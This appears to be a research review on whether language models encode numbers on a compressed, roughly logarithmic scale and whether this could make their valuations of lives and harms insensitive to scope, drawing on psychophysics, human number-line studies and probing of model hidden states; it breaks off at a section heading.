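# Compressed number representations and scope insensitivity in the moral tradeoffs of language models

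## The question and its basic terms

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for a valuation to change much less than the quantity at stake would warrant. Psychologists have found it in studies of charity and public safety, where people often value saving many lives only slightly more than saving a few. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could have the same fault when users ask them to weigh lives saved, people harmed or money lost. One possible cause is how they represent numbers. If a model uses a compressed scale, on which large numbers sit close together, the difference between a thousand lives and a hundred thousand may affect its choices too little.

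Suppose a health ministry can fund one of two programmes at the same price, one saving 1,000 people and the other 100,000. Nearly everyone would pick the larger, and so would a model that is only slightly sensitive to scale, because the choice only requires ranking two numbers. A harder version offers a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 100,000 but otherwise nobody. Someone who values every life equally, and goes by the average number saved, takes the gamble if the chance exceeds 1%. That threshold rises to 10% if value grows with the square root of the number saved, and to 67% if each tenfold increase in lives adds only as much value as the first life did. All three ways of valuing lives favour the larger programme in the easy version, so a test of scope sensitivity has to trade lives against something else, such as risk, money or another good.

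*If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2023; first published in 2007) describes two standards for how the value of saving lives should increase with the number saved. On the first, every life has equal value, so a programme that saves 100 times as many lives is worth 100 times as much. On the second, very large losses are worse than proportional because they threaten the survival of a whole community, so the ratio would exceed 100. A ratio of 10 is too low by either standard. With money, a second million usually matters less to its owner than the first did, so a valuation that flattens may be right. The charge of scope insensitivity is therefore easier to make about lives than about money.

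### Weber, Fechner and Stevens

The notion of a squeezed scale comes from psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a stimulus relates to what people perceive. Its oldest regularity, which Ernst Heinrich Weber described in 1834, concerns the smallest difference that an observer can notice. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2026), in *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, give Weber's law in this form:

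ΔS = k × S

S is the magnitude of the stimulus, ΔS is the smallest detectable increase, and k is the Weber fraction. The same formula applies to numbers if S is the quantity a number represents rather than the digits used to write it. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 needs a difference of 2 to tell a quantity from 10, 200 to tell it from 1,000, and 20,000 to tell it from 100,000. The law is an approximation. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, a meta-analysis, found that discrimination roughly followed the law on average but varied a great deal between studies, and in a few it became easier at higher magnitudes.

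Weber's law covers what an observer can tell apart. Gustav Fechner wanted to know how large things seem, and in 1860 he got from one to the other with an assumption, which *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* sets out: every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount to the sensation. The rest is addition. With a Weber fraction of 0.20, each noticeable step multiplies the stimulus by 1.2. It takes about 25 such steps to climb from 10 to 1,000, and about 25 more from 1,000 to 100,000. Equal ratios take up equal room, which is the defining property of a logarithm. Fechner's law is

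ψ = c × log S

where ψ is the perceived magnitude and c sets the units.

The derivation adds up the steps in a way that is valid only where the Weber fraction is constant, an objection that Luce and Edwards raised in 1958 and *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) recalls. A rival account also fits the same behaviour. Instead of a logarithmic scale with constant noise, an observer might have a linear scale with noise that grows in proportion to the magnitude. An observer with either would confuse 100,000 with 110,000 as readily as 10 with 11. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana report that attempts to separate the two accounts for time perception have given mixed results, partly because nobody has access to the internal representation. Researchers who study language models have that access, which is a good part of the reason for applying psychophysics to models.

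A century after Fechner, S. S. Stevens asked people to rate sensations directly and fitted a power law instead:

ψ = c × S^a

The power a is the Stevens exponent. At 1 the scale is linear, below 1 it compresses, and above 1 it expands. With an exponent of 0.5, a light four times as intense looks twice as bright. Measured exponents vary between experiments, so they are not constants of the mind. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* (Mertens, Mertens and Lerche, 2021) cites values for loudness from 0.24 to 0.85. When participants in that study rated brightness without having to judge in ratios, the data suggested a linear scale, so the rating procedure can produce some of the compression.

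A one-metre ruler with 1 at the left end and 100,000 at the right can illustrate how much the choice of scale matters.

| Scale | Position of 10 | Position of 1,000 | Position of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponent 1) | 0.01 cm | 1 cm | 100 cm |
| Square root (exponent 0.5) | 0.7 cm | 9.7 cm | 100 cm |
| Exponent 0.01 | 19 cm | 59 cm | 100 cm |
| Logarithmic | 20 cm | 60 cm | 100 cm |

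On the linear ruler, 10 and 1,000 almost coincide at the left end, and the interval from 1,000 to 100,000 takes up the other 99 centimetres. On the logarithmic ruler, the intervals from 10 to 1,000 and from 1,000 to 100,000 each take up 40 centimetres.

Any number raised to a power near 0 comes out near 1. With an exponent of 0.01, for example, 100,000 becomes 1.12. But if we stretch the narrow band between 1 and 1.12, the spacing within it is almost logarithmic. In this sense, Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, interprets a Stevens exponent near 0 as a sign of a logarithmic scale. Stretching is harmless for a representation, which has no natural unit, but it is not allowed for a valuation, because saving nobody has a value of zero and that fixes the zero point. A valuation that makes 100,000 lives worth 1.12 times as much as one life is therefore close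 to flat.

### Four value curves

A value curve shows how much a person or a model values an outcome as the number affected grows. The table shows the four shapes used in this report, with the value of saving one life set at 1. The square root is only a convenient example of a curve that flattens, and the power of −0.1 is only a convenient example of one that falls.

| Value curve | 1 life | 10 lives | 1,000 lives | 100,000 lives |
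|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Rising but flattening (square root) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling (power of −0.1) | 1 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The proportional curve is the standard for valuing lives equally, since each life adds the same amount. Slovic takes the flattening curve from psychophysics, in which each further life adds value, but less than the one before, so people would hardly feel a difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88. A logarithmic curve flattens more than a square-root curve. If one life is worth 1 unit and every tenfold increase adds 1 more, 1,000 lives are worth 4 units and 100,000 are worth 6. On a flat curve, the number has no effect, as when donors who saw photographs gave about the same for four pandas as for one.

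The falling curve is called compassion fade. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a decrease in feeling and giving as the number of people in need increases, and suggests that the decrease can begin when the number goes from one to two. The paper also proposes a mixed curve for some decisions about lives, in which value rises more and more slowly and eventually falls.

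The value per life drops in both flattening and fading, so the two are easy to confuse. On the square-root curve, 100,000 lives are worth 316, or about 0.003 each, but the total still rises with every life added. Evidence that "each life counts for less" therefore fits every curve in the table except the proportional one, and only the total distinguishes the rest. The terms are also used inconsistently. Slovic uses "psychophysical numbing" for the flattening and "psychic numbing" for the collapse, while *The elusive power of the individual victim* treats "psychic numbing" and "compassion fade" as synonyms. That study found no difference between charitable appeals for one victim and for many, which looks more like a flat curve than a falling one.

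Compressed numbers could explain why a model's valuation flattens as the number of victims grows, but not why it would give less to eight victims than to one. Any compressed scale still places 100,000 above 1,000. A valuation that simply follows such a scale will flatten, and with enough noise it may look flat, but it will not fall. Slovic likewise argues that the flattening curve does not fully account for the collapse of compassion in people, which he attributes to limits of attention and feeling.

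### A number inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces that a program cuts the text into beforehand. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few digits, and different models use different cuts. Of the 26 test numbers between 1 and 1,000 that Cacioli used, 25 are single tokens for Meta's Llama-3, whereas Mistral's model receives each number as several tokens, digit by digit. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them based on the surrounding text. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. The Llama and Mistral models that Cacioli examined have 32 layers, and each hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. None of these 4,096 numbers is labelled "size", so researchers have to find out whether and how the hidden state represents magnitude.

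One tool is the probe, a simple model trained to predict a property, such as the value of a number, from hidden states. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes linear probes as tests of what information is present in hidden states. Another approach is to examine the representational geometry, the pattern of distances between the hidden states of different items. If numbers are represented on a logarithmic scale, the states for 10 and 20 should be about as far apart as those for 500 and 1,000, whereas on a linear scale the second distance should be fifty times the first.

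The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then refines the base model, partly through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable answers. Developers may add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs that people prefer. A compressed number scale might arise in pretraining, from the text alone, while a habit of valuing lives in a certain way could come from the text or from the people who wrote and rated the answers.

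### Three links between number and choice

The claim that compressed numbers cause scope insensitivity combines three claims, any one of which could be false while the others are true. The first is that the model encodes the magnitude of a number on a compressed scale. The second is that the readout, the computation that turns this internal representation into an answer or a choice, preserves the compression. The third is that the model's valuation of lives, harms or money is compressed as a result.

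The encoding of numbers might not be compressed. A model could store a number digit by digit or on a linear scale, and its value curve could still flatten for some other reason.

The readout may fail to carry the compression into a model's answers for several reasons. Later layers might undo the compression, as the markings on a slide rule do when they let the user read ordinary products from logarithmically spaced numbers. The readout may also draw on something else, such as the exact digits, which remain in the prompt. This is more likely when a model writes out its reasoning before answering and can state that 100,000 is a hundred times 1,000. Or the readout may be missing. Cacioli found the same logarithmic geometry in a base model that could not compare quantities and in its instruction-tuned version, which could.

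For this reason, a successful probe is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) measured the difference between what a probe can decode and what the model uses, with a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Removing components of the hidden states that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for components that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

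A model may handle magnitudes well and still not value outcomes in proportion to them. People who give less for eight sick children than for one do not believe that eight is the smaller number. A model trained on human writing could learn this scope insensitivity directly from the text, regardless of how it encodes numbers. It could equally have learned that every life counts the same, and multiply accordingly, even if its number encoding is compressed. Finding a compressed encoding and a flattening value curve in the same model would therefore not show that the first causes the second. Supporting that causal claim requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which researchers change a hidden state during processing to see whether the output changes. Here they would have to alter the represented magnitude and find that the moral choice changes with it.

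## How people represent the size of numbers

Educated adults can almost always tell which of two digits is larger, but they take longer with some pairs than others. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, used these delays to work out how people reach the answer. People might count from one digit to the other, recall a stored fact about each pair, or compare two magnitudes much as they would compare the lengths of two lines.

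The results favoured magnitudes. As the Psychonomic Society's *More than a line* recounts, people did worse when the digits were close together (2 and 3, compared with 2 and 8) and when both were large (7 and 9, compared with 2 and 4). If people counted, 2 and 8 would be a slower pair than 2 and 3. A memorised list gives no obvious reason for either pattern. A formula that psychologists also use for comparisons of physical stimuli describes both. Leaving aside a fixed time for seeing the digits and responding, it is

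response time = k × log [L / (L − S)]

where L is the larger digit, S the smaller and k a constant. The fraction in brackets is 1.3 for 2 and 8, 2 for 2 and 4, 3 for 2 and 3, and 4.5 for 7 and 9. Doubling both digits leaves it unchanged, so only their ratio matters, as in Weber's law. Here the law holds for written symbols, and a printed 9 is no louder or brighter than a printed 2.

### Two scales that predict the same mistakes

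Ratios matter in this way on either of the scales that fit Weber's law, the logarithmic one with constant noise and the linear one with growing noise. Suppose someone compares a quantity n with a slightly larger quantity m. Their accuracy depends on the gap between the two on the internal scale, divided by the noise:

logarithmic scale, constant noise: log(m/n) / σ

linear scale, growing noise: (m − n) / (w × n) = (m/n − 1) / w

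The constants σ and w set the amount of noise. Both expressions depend only on the ratio m/n, and they are nearly equal when the quantities are similar. For 11 and 10, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.095 and the ratio minus 1 is 0.1. Dehaene (2003), in *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law*, doubted that behaviour alone could ever distinguish the two scales, except possibly through one new method. Theorists had therefore based their arguments on convenience. Charles Gallistel preferred the linear scale because it makes sums and differences easy to compute, while Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux preferred the logarithmic one because it covers a wide range with fewer neurons.

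Logarithmic and linear scales predict different patterns of error. On a logarithmic scale, errors are symmetrical in ratio, so someone who glances at 12 dots will take them for 8 about as often as for 18, since both are off by a factor of 1.5. On a linear scale, errors are symmetrical in absolute terms, so the person would guess 6 as often as 18.

In *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, Nieder and Miller (2003) looked for this asymmetry in two rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a display of dots for 0.8 seconds, waited one second, and then had to release a lever when a display with the same number of dots appeared. The size and position of the dots varied, so the monkeys could not match the displays by appearance alone. Nieder and Miller recorded from 352 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. While the first display was visible, 131 of these neurons responded most strongly to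 one number between one and five, and less to numbers further from it. During the wait, 111 neurons responded in this way.

They then plotted the monkeys' choices and the neurons' responses on four scales and measured how well a symmetrical bell curve fitted the data on each, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| Scale | Monkeys' choices | Neurons, first display | Neurons, during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
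| Linear | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Square root (exponent 0.5) | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Cube root (exponent 0.33) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Logarithmic | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The linear scale fits worst in every column. On the logarithmic scale, the curves also had about the same width for every number, as constant noise predicts. Nieder and Miller describe the differences in fit as consistent but small, which is unsurprising because a slightly lopsided curve is still close to a bell curve. Their data support compression more strongly than they support a logarithm in particular, since the cube root fits nearly as well. Dehaene thought that separating the two would take a wider range than one to five. He also pointed out that the monkeys compressed the numbers even though an exact, evenly spaced code would have served them best, since they had seen all five numbers about equally often in training.

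The brain has more than one code for quantity. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) found neurons in the monkey parietal cortex that had no preferred number. Their activity changed gradually with the number of dots, from 2 to 32. In *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*, Diester and Nieder (2007) trained monkeys to match visual shapes with numbers of items, which is the closest this research comes to using numerals rather than dots. Many prefrontal neurons came to respond to a shape according to the number it stood for, so a learned symbol can engage neurons that represent quantity.

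### Schooling and the number line

Psychologists have also asked people to mark where numbers belong on a line. Siegler and Opfer (2003), in *The Development of Numerical Estimation*, gave this task to second, fourth and sixth graders and to adults. On a line from 0 to 1,000, a logarithmic curve fitted the placements of more than 90% of second graders better than a straight line did. A straight line fitted better for most sixth graders and adults, and fourth graders split roughly in half. A child who spaced numbers evenly on a line from 0 to 100 might still squeeze the larger numbers together on the line to 1,000. Siegler and Opfer concluded that neither a single logarithmic scale nor a linear scale with growing noise describes people of all ages. They argued that each child has several representations and gradually learns which one suits the task.

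Children also get better at telling quantities apart. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Numerical Cognition*, infants can distinguish quantities in a ratio of 2:1 but struggle with 2:3, which most preschoolers find easy. That improvement only requires less noise in how children represent quantities, whereas the change on the number line involves how they space the numbers.

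Western children grow up with rulers, page numbers and lift buttons, so their results cannot show whether number placements become linear through education or simply with age. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008), in *Log or Linear?*, therefore tested 33 adults and children from the Mundurucu, an indigenous people of the Amazon who have few number words and little or no formal schooling. Participants saw a line with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right, and pointed to where other numbers belonged. The numbers came as dots, as sequences of tones, or as spoken words in Mundurucu or Portuguese. A separate block used dots from 10 to 100. The two practice trials covered only the ends of the line, so participants had not been shown where the numbers in between belonged.

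The Mundurucu placed 3 or 4 at the middle of a line from 1 to 10. The midpoint is 3.2 on a logarithmic scale and 5.5 on a linear one. American adults evenly spaced numerals and sets of dots small enough to count. But their schooling had not removed the compressed scale, because they still used it when they had to estimate sets of 10 to 100 dots or sequences of tones.

The effect of schooling was clearest within individuals. The most educated Mundurucu, a group of about ten, placed Portuguese number words linearly but still placed Mundurucu number words and dots logarithmically, although the quantities were the same. Participants with only one or two years of schooling placed the Portuguese words logarithmically too. The group is small, and people who stay longer at school may differ in other ways, such as how much they trade or use money. Still, age or general ability does not easily explain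 why the same people placed number words differently in their two languages. Dehaene and colleagues speculate that measuring, adding and subtracting teach people that each number is exactly one more than the last.

Jessica Cantlon and colleagues suggested instead that the Mundurucu have a linear scale with noise that grows with the number. On this account, the Mundurucu place each number by how similar it seems to the two ends of the line, and similarity depends on ratios. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2009) replied in *Response to Comment on “Log or Linear?”* that this account requires two internal measures, one of similarity and one of distance, and a reason why people cannot easily map distance onto a line. They also argued that it doesn't explain the effect of schooling, because people who had learned to report distance for Portuguese words should have done the same for dots. They judged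 that all the results up to then on the shape of the noise favoured the logarithmic scale.

Using a number line at all may be partly a learned skill. According to *More linear than log?* (2022), adults of the Yupno, an indigenous group in Papua New Guinea, consistently placed quantities at one end of the line or the other.

### Judging proportions instead of sizes

A number line shows both of its ends, which allows a different strategy. To place 25 on a line from 0 to 100, a person can compare the 25 units on its left with the 75 on its right. Barth and Paladino argued in 2011 that people judge proportions in this way, so that their errors do not directly reveal how the mind spaces numbers. In a simple version of the model, the mark for a number n on a line from 0 to N falls at this fraction of the length:

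n^b / [n^b + (N − n)^b]

The power b is the Stevens exponent of the underlying scale. With b = 0.5, a person who marked 25 according to its perceived size relative to 100 would put it halfway along the line. A person who instead compared 25 with the remaining 75 would put it 37% of the way along, and would put 50 exactly in the middle. A compressed scale can therefore produce a fairly linear set of marks.

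People's marks on a number line can also look compressed because they misjudge the endpoint, even if their mental number scale is not compressed. In *Straightening Up*, Matthews and Chesney (2011) tested 67 undergraduates, who spaced numbers evenly on a line from 0 to 31,623. For about half of them, the experimenters then rewrote the right-hand end as 0.999 × 10^4.5, which is almost the same number but which most people in pilot tests took for about 10,000. These students now spread out the smaller numbers and bunched up those above 10,000. A logarithmic curve fitted their median marks at least as well as a straight line (0.91 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect). After they saw a single slide with 16,000 marked near the middle, the straight line fitted much better than the curve (0.99 against 0.69). The slide is unlikely to have changed anyone's mental number scale, but it did show the students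 how large the endpoint was.

Children who are unsure how big 1,000 is could be making the same mistake. In *Developmental Change in Numerical Estimation*, Slusser, Santiago and Barth (2013) found that, at every age tested, the proportion account explained children's marks on the number line better than a shift from a logarithmic to a linear scale did. *The log-linear response function of the bounded number-line task* shows that the familiar pattern can arise whether the underlying scale compresses or expands, and argues against treating it as evidence about how people represent numbers.

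This criticism seriously weakens the number line as direct evidence of the mental scale, but it does not affect the evidence from reaction times for digits or recordings from monkeys. It partly weakens the Mundurucu results. Confusion about the endpoints cannot easily explain the difference between Portuguese and Mundurucu words, because dots marked both ends of the line throughout. But participants may have known the Portuguese words more exactly, or used a different strategy with them.

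### Millions and billions

Even well-educated adults have trouble with very large numbers. On a line from one thousand to one billion, one million belongs about 0.1% of the way from the left end. In *Estimating Large Numbers*, Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) found that about half of the American adults they tested placed numbers in this range linearly. Nearly all the others put one million about halfway along the line.

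These people spaced numbers evenly within each half of the line, which a logarithmic scale would not do. A logarithmic scale would still put a million exactly halfway, as they did, since a million is a thousand times a thousand and a billion is a thousand times a million. The table shows where three numbers would fall on a one-metre line from one thousand to one billion.

| Way of spacing numbers | 1 million | 10 million | 500 million |
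|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 cm | 1 cm | 50 cm |
| Logarithmic | 50 cm | 67 cm | 95 cm |
| Linear within each half | 50 cm | 50.5 cm | 75 cm |

Landy and colleagues suggest that these people treat "thousand, million, billion, trillion" as an evenly spaced list, like "one, two, three, four", which would mean the distortion comes from the number words. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* reports that about 35% of people used this shortcut, but notes that the samples in the two experiments were not large. The same people also tended to be more optimistic about largely ineffective political strategies, so the error can affect more than how people place numbers on a line.

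Size alone does not seem to make numbers hard to judge. In *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities* (2024), participants were about equally accurate on number lines in the thousands and in the millions, with average errors of 0.06 and 0.07. People may become less accurate when a comparison crosses from one scale word to the next, such as from "thousand" to "million".

### What to expect from an adult reading numerals

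A language model receives the number in "100,000 people" as a numeral, so an educated adult reading numerals is a better comparison for it than a monkey looking at dots. The adult has both the exact digits and a rough sense of the number's size, and the task largely determines which of the two the answer reflects.

Adults asked whether 900 or 1,000 is larger should answer correctly, but slightly more slowly than for 100 and 1,000. If they know the range well, they should place 1,000 close to the left end of a line from 0 to 100,000. Compression is more likely to appear when they judge how similar two numbers feel. Dehaene and colleagues cite similarity ratings of written numerals in which educated adults still went by ratio, so 1,000 and 2,000 should seem about as similar as 10,000 and 20,000. Estimates made without calculation should fall between these linear and compressed patterns. Lourenco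 and Longo (2009), in *Multiple spatial representations of number*, asked adults to estimate the midpoint between two numbers without calculating, and found evidence of both compressed and linear scales in that one task.

The written form of a number also has some effect on how people judge its size. Adults in *Left digit bias in children's and adults' paper-and-pencil number line estimation* (2025) placed 798 and 802 too far apart on a number line from 0 to 1,000, but did not do this with neighbouring numbers that share a first digit. Neither a logarithmic nor a linear scale would produce a jump at 800. Researchers who test a language model only on round numbers, or only on numbers just above and below a round number, could mistake an effect of the digits for a property of the model's scale.

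Of these human measures, similarity ratings are the most comparable to the distances between a model's hidden states. People whose ratings depend on the ratio between two numbers can still do exact arithmetic.

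## How language models represent the size of numbers

Studies of how language models encode numbers have reported a logarithmic scale, a linear one, and a separate code for each digit. Most of these findings are compatible, because the studies measured different things and used the word "linear" in two senses.

The table shows how far apart four codes would place the same pairs of numbers. Two are the linear and logarithmic scales. The third is a digit-string code, in which distance is based on how many characters must change to turn one number into the other. The fourth is a circular digit code, which arranges the ten digits in a circle, with 9 next to 0, and measures distance in steps around it.

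| Pair | Difference (linear) | Ratio (logarithmic) | Characters to change | Steps around the digit circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 1 | 1.005 | 3 | 3 |
| 800 and 900 | 100 | 1.125 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 and 500 | 400 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 and 900 | 800 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Both magnitude scales place 199 next to 200, although the two numbers share no digits. The digit circles put 100 closer to 900 than to 500, whereas any scale of size would put it closer to 500.

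### Projecting numbers onto a line

One way to look for a number line in a model is to project its hidden states onto a single dimension. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) did this in *Number Representations in LLMs* with six open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts had the form "12=12, 1003=1003, 95=95, 112=", which a model should continue by repeating the last number. They recorded the hidden state at the final equals sign. The numbers they tested were 1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020, and similar ranges around higher powers of ten.

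Principal component analysis then found the direction along which the hidden states differed most, and each number received a position on that line. To describe the spacing, AlQuabeh and colleagues fitted a scaling index, β, to the steps between the average positions p of neighbouring clusters:

p(i+1) − p(i) ≈ α × β^i

Here i counts the clusters and α sets the units. On a linear scale, the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times as long as the step from 100 to 1,000, so the index is 10. On a logarithmic scale the steps are equal and the index is 1. An index below 1 means stronger compression than on a logarithmic scale. If the scale follows a power law, the base-10 logarithm of the index is the Stevens exponent, so an index of 2 corresponds to an exponent of 0.30.

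The table gives each model's index and, in brackets, the quality of the ordering, where 1 means the positions rise in perfect numerical order and 0 means they have no order.

| Model | Numbers, main direction | Random letters, main direction | Numbers, direction fitted to their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 (0.97) | 1.21 (0.45) | 2.62 (0.93) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 (0.94) | 0.53 (0.89) | 4.65 (0.78) |
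| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 (0.95) | 0.80 (0.11) | 1.15 (0.96) |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 (0.96) | 0.60 (0.89) | 14.87 (0.88) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 (0.41) | 0.16 (0.56) | 2.00 (0.93) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 (0.93) | 0.47 (0.57) | 1.93 (0.91) |

Along the main direction, every index lies between 0.54 and 1.33. Even 1.33 corresponds to a Stevens exponent of only 0.12, which is still close to logarithmic, although AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the higher values as approaching linear spacing. The spacing result for Llama-3.1-8B means little because its ordering, at 0.41, is too weak.

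The last column comes from partial least squares, which finds a direction that tracks the actual values of the numbers. The indices in this column range from 1.15 to 14.87, and Mistral's varied widely between runs. AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that this method distorts the natural spacing. They have a point, because a few very large numbers dominate the target and pull the fit towards a direction that spreads them out. But such directions do exist in the hidden states, and later layers could use them. The model does not necessarily use the main direction, even though the numbers differ most along it.

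AlQuabeh and colleagues used the letter strings as a control for length, making them as long as the tokenised numbers. Letters stand for no magnitude, so the strings should not form a number line. In Pythia, however, they produced almost the same index as the numbers and were ordered nearly as well, and Mistral's letter strings were also well ordered and compressed. This is probably because a number's length grows with its logarithm (1,000 has four digits and 1,000,000 has seven). A model that represented only length would therefore seem to have a logarithmic scale, especially in a test with numbers clustered around powers of ten. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because the main direction accounted for 31% of the variation among Pythia's numbers but only 16% among its letter strings.

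### Measuring distances between hidden states

In the six models, a single line captured only 31% to 60% of the variation between numbers. Cacioli instead kept all the dimensions and measured the distance between every pair of hidden states. The test used 26 numbers: 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and then 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Each number appeared in five sentences, such as "The number 40 is a quantity", and Cacioli averaged the five hidden states. Cacioli mainly tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with hypotheses registered in advance. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B was added later.

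The 26 numbers form 325 pairs. For each layer, Cacioli compared three formulas for the distance d between the states for numbers n and m:

linear: d = p + q × |n − m|

logarithmic: d = p + q × |log n − log m|

power law: d = p + q × |n^a − m^a|

The constants p and q are free, and a is the Stevens exponent. In the Llama layers with the clearest pattern, the logarithmic formula explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance (an R² of 0.83 to 0.88), while the linear formula explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic formula fit better than the linear one at all 16 layers in the second half of both main models, with two different measures of distance. It also fit better in Qwen, but its R² there was at most 0.54 in every layer except the last.

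The result also held for durations from one second to a year and lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. But for durations, the power law fitted better than the logarithm at 9 of Llama's 16 layers, so the compression of time may be slightly weaker.

Cacioli tested several simpler explanations for the pattern. The number of digits accounted for only 8% to 15% of the variation in the distances, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm of the number. In a check on how the text splits into tokens, R² changed by just 0.006. Small numbers are also more common in text than large ones, so the pattern might have reflected how often each token appeared in a model's training data. To test this, Cacioli matched the numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency. The representations of these nouns were organized by meaning and hardly at all by frequency.

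These controls do not rule out a digit-based code alongside the logarithmic one. Counting digits does not account for which digits two numbers share, and the test set has no pair like 199 and 200, which are close in value but share no digits. The test set is also badly suited to finding the waves, or repeating patterns, that other researchers report. Apart from 15, every number in it from 10 upwards is a multiple of ten, so a wave that repeats every ten numbers would have the same height at all of those multiples. Cacioli did not look for such waves, having planned to do so only if the three formulas fitted badly, which they did not.

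The distances also can't show that the scale is logarithmic rather than compressed in some other way. Cacioli accepts that any smooth compression would produce similar rank correlations. The linear formula clearly fails over this range, but a curve that flattens somewhat more or less than a logarithm could fit the distances about as well as the logarithm does.

### The exponent of 0.01

Cacioli's power-law fit gave a Stevens exponent of about 0.01 for numbers in all three models. Such close agreement is surprising because the models have different training data and tokenisers. A possible reason is that a power law with an exponent near 0, once stretched by the free constant q, gives almost the same spacing as a logarithm.

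Very small exponents are therefore almost impossible to tell apart. On a line from 1 to 1,000, a logarithmic scale puts 31.6 exactly halfway. An exponent of 0.01 puts it 49.1% of the way along, and −0.01 puts it at 50.9%. If the best fit lay at zero or below, a fitting program with a lower limit of 0.01 would always return 0.01. Cacioli's paper does not give the range of exponents allowed, so such a limit is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. A negative exponent would not be surprising, since the indices below 1 that AlQuabeh and colleagues found correspond to negative exponents. The fitted value is best taken to mean that the scale is at least roughly logarithmic.

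Cacioli also concludes that the models compress magnitude more than any human sense does, citing exponents for the senses that range from about 0.33 for brightness to 3.5 for electric shock. This comparison is weak because it matches people's ratings of sensations against distances inside a network. Recordings of neurons that respond to number would be a fairer match, and Nieder and Miller found that a logarithmic scale also fitted such recordings best. Distances between hidden states can also overstate the compression, because if the states lie along a curve, the straight line between two distant numbers is shorter than the path along the curve.

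### Probes that predict a logarithm

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, seem to find the opposite. AlQuabeh and colleagues cite their work for the assumption that models space numbers evenly, and Cacioli describes it as evidence against a logarithmic scale. But the probes that Zhu and colleagues trained do not predict the number x. They predict its logarithm:

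log₂ x ≈ w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, and w and b are weights that the probe learns. The probe is linear because it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. If that sum gives log x, doubling x always moves the state by the same amount along the probe's direction, as on a logarithmic scale. Zhu and colleagues took logarithms to keep the calculation stable over a wide range, not to compare the two kinds of spacing. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) correctly describes the earlier result as linearity "in log-space".

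Zhu and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms at every layer. Digit count alone could produce a strong correlation, because it explains about 99% of the variation in the logarithms when numbers are spread evenly over these lengths. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions fell into horizontal bands, one for each length. By layer 10 they followed the individual numbers closely, and in late layers they became noisier again.

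Even at the best layers, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number, and a more flexible, nonlinear probe did no better overall. On a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10 billion, an error of 1% is about one two-thousandth of the range, so a probe's predictions can correlate almost perfectly with magnitude and still be off by more than 1%.

Yuchi and colleagues provide better evidence that the scale captures more than digit count. They probed seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using numbers of two to nine digits in both ordinary and scientific notation. Their best probe for Mistral-7B had an R² above 0.998 and a typical error of 2.3%. Digit count alone would give an R² of about 0.988, so the probe explained most of the variance that digit count left unexplained.

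But the precision depended heavily on the prompt. A probe trained on decimal numbers dropped to an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation dropped to 0.34 on decimals. On numbers in real scientific papers, the best probe for Mistral had an R² of 0.51 and a typical error of 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the model may encode numbers with different roles in a text along different directions in its hidden state, which a single probe would not capture.

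### Digits and waves

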